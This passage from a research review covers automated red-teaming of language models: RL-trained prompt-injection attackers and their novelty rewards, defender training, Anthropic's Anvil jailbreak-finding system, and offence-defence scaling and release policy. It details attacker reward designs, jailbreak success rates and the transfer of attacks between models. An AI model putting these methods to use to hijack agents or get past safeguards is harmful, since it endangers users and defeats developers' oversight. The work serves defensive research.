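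The likely explanation is a form of mode collapse that ordinary measures of variety don't detect. An attacker finds one trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, and rewords it for each new task. PISmith's entropy reward and RL-Hammer's optional variety rewards both measure differences in the text, so an attacker can satisfy them by rephrasing. The agent is then exposed to thousands of versions of a few tricks. As Zorz points out, a company that says it tested its agent against thousands of successful attacks may have tested it against far fewer kinds of attack.

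### Paying for new strategies

PIPETTE-Red gets an extra reward when a successful attack uses a strategy that it hasn't used before. To measure this, a language model first describes how each successful attack redirects the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. A program converts each description into a list of numbers, and then looks for a small set of basic strategies that can be combined to reproduce all of them. It does this by minimizing:

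½‖X − DΓ‖² + α‖Γ‖₁

X contains the descriptions, D contains the basic strategies, and Γ records how much of each strategy goes into each description. The first term measures how badly the combinations reproduce the descriptions. The second term adds up the absolute values of the amounts in Γ, so it favours explanations that use only a few strategies at a time, and α sets how strongly it does so.

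When a new attack succeeds, a judge model looks at the known strategies closest to it and rates how completely they explain the attack. The program rescales the rating to a coverage score between 0 and 1, and the extra reward is:

success × (1 − coverage)

Success is 1 if the attack worked and 0 if it didn't. A working attack with coverage of 0.9 earns an extra 0.1, and one with coverage of 0.2 earns an extra 0.8. A failed attack earns nothing extra however original it is, which stops the attacker from writing novel nonsense. The program updates the set of strategies at regular intervals and keeps the old ones, so the attacker can't earn the extra reward again by returning to an earlier trick.

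He and colleagues used the same score to check how well each attacker's strategies explained a separate family of attacks that none of the attackers had seen. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer levelled off at about 0.20, PISmith stagnated or declined, and PIPETTE-Red reached about 0.60. On the Llama model, RL-Hammer levelled off at about 0.35 and PIPETTE-Red reached 0.77.

PIPETTE-Red's attacks produced the most resistant defender in all four settings. PIPETTE-Red also broke the most practice tasks and collected the most attacks, so variety may not be the only reason. He and colleagues say they haven't proved that poor coverage causes weak defences. They also say nobody has checked the judge's ratings against human ones.

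### What the defender can learn from a score

In every row of the table, supervised fine-tuning gave a more resistant defender than RL did. It trains the agent to repeat the actions it took when there was no attack, so the agent always has a good answer to copy, even if it would never have found one under attack. But supervised fine-tuning also made the agent less useful. After supervised fine-tuning on PIPETTE-Red's attacks, the Llama agent completed 30% of ordinary tasks, down from 40%. After RL it completed 35%.

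RL probably made the agent less useful because the reward did not distinguish between kinds of failure. The agent earned 1 for finishing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's, and 0 otherwise. It therefore scored 0 both when it obeyed the attacker and when it ignored the attack but gave up on the user's task, although these mistakes need opposite corrections.

PIPETTE adds a reward for each token the agent writes. During training, the developer knows exactly which text is the attack. A program can therefore calculate how likely the agent would have been to write the same token if it had been told to ignore that text, and how likely if it had been told to obey it:

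r = log(p_ignore / p_obey)

If a token has a probability of 0.6 under the first instruction and 0.2 under the second, its score is 1.1, and if the probabilities are reversed, its score is −1.1. PIPETTE subtracts the average score, limits extreme values and adds the result to the usual advantage. This also helps with the missing-reward problem on the defender's side, because token scores can still differ when every reply in a group earns the same overall reward.

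The full method also trains the agent to look for planted instructions before it acts and to check whether each planned action serves the user's request. With both additions, the Qwen agent completed 65% of ordinary tasks, up from 62% before any training, and the Llama agent completed 41%.

He and colleagues then tested the finished defenders against searches of about 250 attempts per task. The stronger search hijacked an unprotected 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on 70% of the 40 tasks. SecOPD reduced this to 30% and PIPETTE to 5%. On gpt-oss-20b, PIPETTE reduced the hijacking rate from 92.5% to 10%. The larger Qwen model became somewhat less useful under attack, finishing 90% of the users' tasks instead of 97.5%.

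These searches used a 4-billion-parameter model that had no special training as an attacker. Such training seems to make a large difference. The search broke SecOPD's version of the Qwen model on 30% of tasks after hundreds of attempts, while the attacker that Yin and colleagues trained broke it in 87% of cases within ten attempts, despite never having trained on that model. The two teams used different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. Even so, PIPETTE's 5% could rise considerably against a trained attacker.

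PIPETTE trains its attacker once and its defender once. He et al. would like to repeat the cycle, because a hardened agent may have new weaknesses, but they expect that an attacker starting afresh might succeed too rarely to learn. A possible solution is to use the curriculum, beginning the second round with an attacker that has already practised on less resistant agents.

### Anvil: an attacker without special training

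Anthropic instead had its own Claude models attack Claude's safeguards. Skye and Eam describe the system, Anvil, as using Claude both to search for jailbreaks and to design better safeguards. Anvil inspired their attempt to repair a stripped Gemma model.

In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty combined, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). A bug bounty pays outsiders who report weaknesses. The goal covered the classifiers that screen conversations for help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic met the goal in October 2026, ahead of its January 2027 deadline, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers since April. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026) reported the result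 at the time.

A fuller account followed in November, when Anthropic announced Anvil by name. The Chinese technology publication 智东西 covered it in *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026). Anvil starts many independent Claude sessions, each of which talks to the protected model, studies the replies and adjusts its next attempt. Researchers can suggest starting strategies.

In the biology test, Anvil tried the eight bug bounty questions against three generations of classifiers. It found a more serious jailbreak than people had in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and classifier, and an equally serious one in the last. This took one to two days. In one of the bounties, people spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a serious jailbreak for only one of the eight questions.

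Anvil did even better in cybersecurity, where the protected model had to carry out a complete attack in a simulated environment. Anvil succeeded in all 24 combinations of task and model, taking between half an hour and three and a half hours on each. Outside experts tried 22 of the combinations and reported 11 successes, but only two counted under Anthropic's stricter rule, because in the other nine they had used a less protected model to write or run some of the code.

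In a third test, Anvil and human experts tried to get models to reveal private reasoning that Anthropic hides from users. Anvil found its first substantial leak after 435 requests, while the human experts needed about 102,200. The worst leaks each side found were about equally serious, so Anvil's advantage here was speed and the number of tasks it covered.

People still used a wider range of strategies than Anvil. Anthropic had Claude sort samples of biology attacks from people and Anvil into 54 types. People used 48 types and Anvil used 36, with 30 in common. Anvil's attacks scored higher on average in 21 of the 30 shared types, and the types only Anvil used tended to score higher than those only people used. If variety matters as much for defence as He and colleagues suspect, developers have reason to pay human testers even when a machine finds the most serious jailbreaks.

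The comparison also gave Anvil some advantages. It can run many sessions at once, so hours are only a rough measure of effort. It has tools for probing the classifiers' scores, which outsiders don't normally see. An attacker can use these scores to tell which failed attempts came closest to succeeding.

### How much depends on RL

智东西 describes no RL training of the attacker. Anvil relies mainly on Claude's existing ability to reason and act as an agent, and it succeeds more often with more capable Claude models. Claude's general abilities come partly from RL, like those of other current models, but that training didn't have to be about attacking.

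Tools also made a large difference. With a similar budget, Anvil completed 118 of 124 cybersecurity tasks, while Anthropic's best earlier system completed 75. The earlier system could rewind a conversation, but it couldn't probe the classifiers' scores or explore complex strategies the way Anvil could.

A strong model with good tools and plenty of attempts can evidently do much of what researchers had trained smaller models to do. The missing-reward problem also affects it less, because it can read a refusal and work out what to change. RL on attacks matters most when the attacker starts out weak, like the 4-billion-parameter model that Yin and colleagues used, which had almost no success before training. RL may still improve a strong model, since GPT-Red solved scenarios on which the untrained GPT-5.5 had stalled.

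Anvil also helped Anthropic improve its safeguards by letting the company compare successive versions of the classifiers that prevent reasoning leaks. Anvil needed 2,631 requests to get a substantial leak from Opus 5.5 in half of its sessions against an early version, and 9,003 against the current one. In real traffic, the success rate of attempts to extract reasoning from Fable 5.1 fell from 33.8% to zero. Anthropic made other changes over the same period, so it doesn't credit Anvil with the whole improvement. None of this required RL on Claude itself either, because a company can replace a classifier without retraining the model behind it.

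Outsiders can't easily copy Anvil with the public version of Claude. When Anthropic turned on safeguards for the attacking copy of Claude, they blocked 97% of sessions, usually at the first request. But those safeguards don't apply to a small open-weight model, and RL on the right series of practice targets turned one into an effective attacker.

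## 2019 to 2026: Whether attackers or defenders gain as training scales

Attackers and defenders both improved as they put more into training, which leaves open who gains when both put in more. Strategists study the same question about armies using the offence-defence balance, which compares what an attacker must spend to succeed with what a defender must spend to prevent it. Many writers had treated this balance as a fixed ratio, so that if $3 million of attacking forces just beat $1 million of defending ones, $6 million would just beat $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that the ratio can change as spending grows, and that growth often favours attackers at first and defenders later.

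One of their examples is a search for flaws in software. Suppose a program has N undiscovered flaws. An attacker puts in enough effort to find A of them and a defender enough to find D, and they search independently. The defender fixes every flaw it finds. As long as neither A nor D exceeds N, the attacker can expect to be left with this many usable flaws:

A × (N − D) / N

Suppose there are ten flaws and the attacker can use only those the defender has not found. If each side finds one, the attacker has 0.9 usable flaws on average. If each finds five, the average rises to 2.5. It falls to 1.6 if each finds eight, and to zero if each finds all ten. The attacker gains at first because the two sides tend to find different flaws. Later, the defender has found so many that few remain for the attacker to use.

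Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that are together enough to produce this pattern. The first two explain the attacker's early gains. The defender's coverage must have gaps that an attacker can exploit, and one gap must be enough for some success. Language models clearly meet both conditions. The other two explain why the defender eventually wins. Full protection at a given point must stop attacks there, and the defender must be able to protect every point.

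Language models only partly meet the third condition. Fixing a software flaw removes it, whereas training on an attack usually just makes the attack less likely to work. The fourth is even more doubtful. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, write the aim of adversarial training as:

min over f: E[max over t in T: loss(f(t(x)), y)]

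Here f is the model, x is an input, y is the correct response, and T is the set of changes an attacker can make to the input without changing the correct response. The developer trains the model to perform as well as possible under the most damaging change in T. The developer therefore has to know what is in T, but nobody can list in advance every way of rewording a request.

The problem may be smaller than it looks if most attacks are versions of a limited number of strategies. Anthropic sorted a large sample of attacks into only 54 types. But new abilities, such as reading images or using tools, create new weaknesses, whereas the software model assumes that no new flaws appear during the contest.

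When full coverage is impossible, growth on both sides may keep favouring the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe think missile defence is probably such a case. If each defensive missile has a 90% chance of stopping its target, then on average one missile gets through when ten face ten defensive ones, and ten get through when a hundred face a hundred. A chatbot that usually refuses harmful requests is in a similar position, because more requests produce more harmful answers. However, its developer doesn't need a new defence for each request, and more training can lower the failure rate for all of them at once.

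Defenders also benefit if both sides search in similar ways, because both then find the same flaws. For example, OpenAI and outside researchers discovered the fake chain-of-thought attack at about the same time. Such overlap may not be typical, since the most thorough study available in 2019 of flaws in ordinary software suggested, though not conclusively, that attackers and defenders rarely find the same ones.

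### Computing power for attack and defence

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) measured how the balance between attackers and defenders changes with scale in language models. The team, mostly from the California research organisation FAR.AI, used models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. Most of the tests used classifiers, such as models that decide whether an email is spam, because it is easy to tell whether an attack on a classifier has worked. The attacks added a short string of tokens to the text. In each round of adversarial training, the researchers attacked the current model, added 200 of the resulting examples to a pool, and trained the model on a mixture of attacked and ordinary text.

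Five rounds cut attack success on several tasks from above 90% to below 20%. But an attacker could recover some of its success by spending more computing power. The researchers calculated how much it would need to keep succeeding 2% of the time. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the results form roughly straight lines, which means that:

attack computing ∝ (training computing)^s

If s is 1, the attacker has to double its compute whenever the defender does. If s is 0.5, the attacker needs only twice as much compute when the defender uses four times as much for training. Howe and colleagues found that s was below 1 for every model size they studied, so the attacker gained when both sides doubled their compute.

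Larger models were harder to attack after adversarial training with the same amount of compute. If that trend continued, attacking a large enough model would take more compute than defending it. This is an extrapolation from small models, though, and the trend describes only how each side's compute needs grow, not which side needs more at the start. The attacker in these tests also had to use more compute for each new text it attacked, while the developer trained the model only once.

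Unfamiliar attacks were a bigger problem for the defender. The models had trained against strings at the end of a text. The larger models kept most of their resistance when the string was 90% of the way through, but no model reliably resisted a string at the beginning. An RL attacker can change far more than a string's position, so the defender may fare worse against such attackers than these lines suggest.

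### The gap in ability between attacker and target

Attackers also improve when they use better models. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models. The attackers were ordinary language models instructed to use four known jailbreaking methods, with up to 25 attempts per request. The team first fine-tuned away the attackers' own safeguards so that they wouldn't refuse.

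More capable models were both better attackers and harder targets. The researchers measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and calculated the gap between an attacker with score a and a target with score t:

gap = log(a / (1 − a)) − log(t / (1 − t))

They then fitted a curve for each target. For the median curve, if q is the share of requests on which the attacker succeeds:

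log(q / (1 − q)) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

The best attacker in the study scored about 62%. According to this curve, such an attacker would succeed on 71% of requests against a target that scores 38%, on 31% against an equally capable target, and on 7% against one that scores 82%. People and other attackers whose abilities stay the same should therefore find each new generation of models harder to break, but every stronger open-weight model threatens the systems already in use.

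Four early Llama models were much more resistant to attack than their exam scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that Meta's safety training was responsible, though Llama 2 was also known for refusing harmless requests. They warn that special training could also make a weak model a much better attacker than its exam score suggests. Trained attackers often did badly against newer models at the time, but in 2026 Yin and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model that attacked much better than its exam score suggested.

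### More reasoning before each answer

A developer can also use extra computing power when the model answers, instead of when it trains. Zaremba and colleagues, at OpenAI, let two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, think for longer before replying, without training them against the attacks. On tasks with a clear right answer, attack success often fell towards zero as the models reasoned more. In one task, the attacker tried to make the model answer "42" to an arithmetic problem. In another, a web page contained planted instructions to output a particular word.

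Extra reasoning didn't reliably stop models from giving harmful help, because attackers found wordings that left it unclear whether an answer would break the rules. Longer reasoning can help a model apply a clear rule, but it can't make up for a rule the developer left unclear.

Later research found further limits. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, saw a similar benefit in smaller open models, but found that longer reasoning makes a model easier to attack if the attacker has access to the intermediate steps. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning helps most when a model is already fairly robust, for example after adversarial training, and therefore suggests combining the two. In 2026, extra reasoning gave GPT-5.6 Terra little protection against a trained attacker.

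### How long experts need

Expert time is a more direct measure of how much effort an attack takes. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares two models released six months apart and finds that, for certain kinds of malicious request, one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as the other. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the institute, puts the times at about 10 minutes and 7 hours. According to the government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the experts were looking for a universal jailbreak. They found weaknesses in every system they tested.

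Protection varied by subject even within one model. Davies describes a model on which a jailbreak for biological misuse took about 5 hours, while a jailbreak for other harmful subjects took about 10 minutes. Open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

Davies attributes the progress to investment in safeguards, such as separate classifiers, rather than to more capable models. In the institute's tests, benchmark scores explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks. In tests by Panfilov and colleagues, a curve based on exam scores explained 83%, after they excluded the four unusual Llama models. The results probably differ because Panfilov and colleagues gave every target the same safety instructions and used a small set of automated attacks, while the institute's experts faced whatever safeguards each company had built. General ability may help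 a model resist a weak attacker, but investment in safeguards seems to matter more against a skilled one.

By 2026 some companies were protecting their models far better than others. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what an attacker would have to spend to reliably get four leading models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In July, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted attack. FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard consisting entirely of defences that developers already use, so the weaker results don't seem to be due to a lack of known defences.

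Gray Swan, a company that runs public contests in breaking AI models, has seen a similar change. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026), its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, says that contestants in 2024 could break some open Chinese models within minutes and usually broke leading closed models within about a day. Models have since become substantially more robust, and fewer people are able and willing to attack them.

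If an attacker can automate the work, it matters less that human experts take longer to do it. Anthropic automated it with Anvil, although Anvil had tools that outsiders lack.

### Counting repeated attempts

A low success rate per attempt may not protect a model from an attacker who can keep trying. GPT-Red's direct injections, for example, worked on GPT-5.6 Sol 0.05% of the time. If every attempt has the same independent chance p of working, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The attacker reaches even odds when:

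n = log(0.5) / log(1 − p)

If each attempt independently has a probability p = 0.0005 of succeeding, an attacker needs about 1,386 attempts for a 50% chance of at least one success and about 5,990 for a 95% chance. A program could send that many if nobody limited its queries or closed its account.

Attempts in real tests are far from independent. The table compares the results that independence would predict with the measured ones. The first four rows come from Yin and colleagues' tests of GPT-5.6 Terra. The last comes from *Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment* (Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026). That paper's attack, LIAR, uses the small model GPT-2, with no training, to write many different endings for a harmful request. The results in that row are averages over six older target models.

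| Test | Success with one attempt | Within ten, if independent | Within ten, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terra, all cases | 18.3% | 87% | 45.0% |
| Terra, GitHub | 29.2% | 97% | 58.3% |
| Terra, everyday chores | 17.9% | 86% | 45.0% |
| Terra, shopping | 7.9% | 56% | 31.7% |
| LIAR | 32.7% | 98% | 60.0% |

Assuming that attempts are independent overestimates the attacker's success rate, because the attacker breaks some cases easily and others hardly ever. Differences between the three kinds of task explain only a little of this variation. If attempts were independent within each kind, the overall rate on Terra would still be about 80%, so most of the variation must come from differences between individual cases.

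As an extreme example, suppose 45% of cases each break 41% of the time and the rest never break. One attempt then succeeds about 18% of the time and ten attempts about 45%, much as on Terra, and an eleventh would add almost nothing. The truth is probably less extreme, since LIAR's success kept rising slowly, to 79.5% within 100 attempts.

Beetham and colleagues also have a theoretical result about repeated sampling. They compare the best of N sampled attacks with the attacks that an ideal version of the same attacker would write. The difference in average reward is at most:

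KL(ideal attacker ‖ actual attacker) / (N − 1)

If the KL divergence is 10, the limit is 1.1 for ten samples and 0.1 for 101. Repeated sampling can therefore achieve much of what training an attacker would. But the theorem only compares an attacker with an improved version of itself, and does not guarantee that even the improved version can break the target.

Clustering also changes what a developer should do about a low average. A rate of 0.05% could mean that every case breaks once in 2,000 attempts, or that one case in 2,000 breaks every time. Limiting queries helps a lot in the first situation. In the second, an attacker who finds the weak case needs only one query, but the developer has a specific fault to find and fix.

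Some cases that resist ten attempts may still fall to the same attacker after further training, as happened with Muse Spark 1.2.

### Which advantages hold up

Attackers can study a finished defence before they act, which was enough to defeat most of the 12 defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The developer of a closed model can respond by updating it, but this may not help much against an attacker who already knows the model. When Meta replaced Muse Spark 1.2 with version 1.3, the rate at which an attacker trained only on OpenAI's models succeeded within ten attempts fell by more than a third. The rate fell by only about a tenth for the attacker that Yin and colleagues had also trained on Muse Spark 1.2. Replacing a classifier is quicker than retraining a model, so companies that use several layers of protection can respond faster.

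Attackers also have the advantage of needing only one success, but how much this helps depends on their goal. An attacker who wants one particular dangerous answer may find that the safeguards almost never fail on that request. But instructions planted on a popular web page can reach thousands of agents, and the attacker benefits from any that follow them.

Developers of closed models can see the weights, the model's private reasoning and the logs of suspicious queries. Attackers can avoid much of this scrutiny by training on another model and sending only finished attacks to the target. RL-Hammer's attacks hardly ever transferred to GPT-5 in 2025, but a year later the attacker trained on Terra had some success against all six unfamiliar models. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* (September 2026), an interview, also describes jailbreaks that people found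 on small open-weight models and that worked directly on leading systems. Transfer is still unreliable, but it now seriously weakens the argument that private weights and logs keep a model safe.

Large developers have far more computing power than most attackers, but they must spread their effort over many kinds of misuse, while an attacker can concentrate on one. Results from Howe and colleagues suggest that a developer would have to keep increasing its lead to hold attack success steady, at least for a model of fixed size.

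The need to stay useful greatly hampers some defenders, as it did with PIGuard, but Google and OpenAI made models more resistant without reporting any noticeable loss of ability. Attackers have a similar constraint, since a retrained model is little use to them if it becomes incompetent, but RL has made that constraint easier to meet.

The table shows which side each factor favours for three kinds of access.

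| Factor | Closed model | Closed model with a fine-tuning service | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can respond last | Developer, if it keeps updating | Developer, if it checks every tuned copy | Attacker |
| One success is enough | Attacker, within query limits | Attacker, within query limits | Attacker, with unlimited private attempts |
| Weights and logs | Developer | Developer, but customers can change the model's behaviour | Attacker, because it has the weights and the developer sees no logs |
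| Computing power | Developer | Developer | Developer before release, little help afterwards |
| Staying useful | Attacker | Attacker, since strict checks also block honest customers | Attacker, since retraining costs little ability |
| Speed of repair | Developer, especially for classifiers | Developer, but tuned copies may need separate repairs | Attacker, since old copies never change |
| Transfer of attacks | Attacker | Attacker | Attacker, who can also practise on an exact copy |

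### A verdict for each kind of access

Defenders of closed models have probably been gaining since 2024, provided that the company invests heavily in safeguards. Expert attackers need much longer to succeed than they did, and two of the four models on FAR.AI's leaderboard withstood an attack budget that broke the other two. Attacks take more effort but are still possible. Defenders have gained most on a few subjects, such as biological weapons, and against direct prompt injection. Models remain much less secure against indirect injection.

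This conclusion could change if someone trained an RL attacker directly against one of the best-defended models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol. The models that broke for under $300 show that companies that invest less in defense can't rely on the general trend.

Attackers can also use a company's fine-tuning service, and who gains depends on how much of the training they control. A customer who chooses both the prompts and the reward can attempt reward reversal without having the weights. The company can inspect the training data and the reward, test the finished model and keep separate classifiers around it. If it does all of this, the defender is somewhat worse off than with an ordinary closed model. If it doesn't, attackers gain as training improves, because the company is giving them better tools and a more capable model to use them on. There is less evidence about fine-tuning services, since most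 experiments on reward reversal used downloaded models.

Attackers gain as training scales if the model is open-weight. More safety training protects ordinary users, but an attacker can cheaply undo it by retraining the model, and a more capable model is more useful to the attacker once it stops refusing. Defences such as TokenBuncher may only delay an attacker, so the protection most likely to last is for the model to lack dangerous knowledge.

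A business that runs an open-weight model for its customers has some protection, because customers can't retrain its copy. The business can also add filters and move to a newer version. But attackers can still practise on their own identical copy, where the business can't monitor them.

### What developers should release

Publishing an attacker model would help other companies and outside researchers test defences. It could also favour defenders because, as Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest, two sides using the same tool tend to find the same weaknesses, which helps a defender who can fix them. But if the attacker also works well against models it wasn't trained on, publishing it would endanger every older or downloaded model still in use.

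Yin and colleagues published their code, while OpenAI has kept GPT-Red private. A compromise is to publish methods and results after developers have had time to respond, and to give the trained attacker only to vetted testers. Gray Swan already runs private contests in which vetted participants sign confidentiality agreements and sometimes attack models without guardrails. However, whoever chooses the testers may leave out independent researchers. Keeping an attacker private also helps only for a limited time, because ordinary models become better attackers as their general abilities improve.

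Outside researchers could study reward reversal and defences against it in detail because companies had published model weights. Open weights also let people run a model privately and adapt it without a company's permission. The main argument against releasing them is that a release is permanent. A strong open model can also be used to attack other models, and Panfilov and colleagues recommend that developers retest existing systems whenever a substantially stronger model appears.

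Withholding one model's weights usually delays the danger rather than preventing it. The UK AI Security Institute put the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months in 2025, and Raschka estimated a gap of about three months for December 2026. A delay is valuable if defenders use it, for example to fix software flaws before attackers get a model that can find them. The decision to release weights should therefore depend on what the model could do after hostile retraining, and on how much danger that would add beyond models people can already download. OpenAI considered both before it released gpt-oss. If a model adds little danger, the benefits of openness are a good reason to release it.

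Fine-tuning access is easier to reverse, so a company can experiment with it. It could let every customer train on examples that pass a safety check, but allow only verified customers to write their own rewards. It could also run its safety tests on each tuned model before the customer can use it. But these checks slow down honest customers and may require the company to inspect private data. They can also block people with good reasons to train on dangerous-looking material, such as a security firm that wants a model to recognise attacks.
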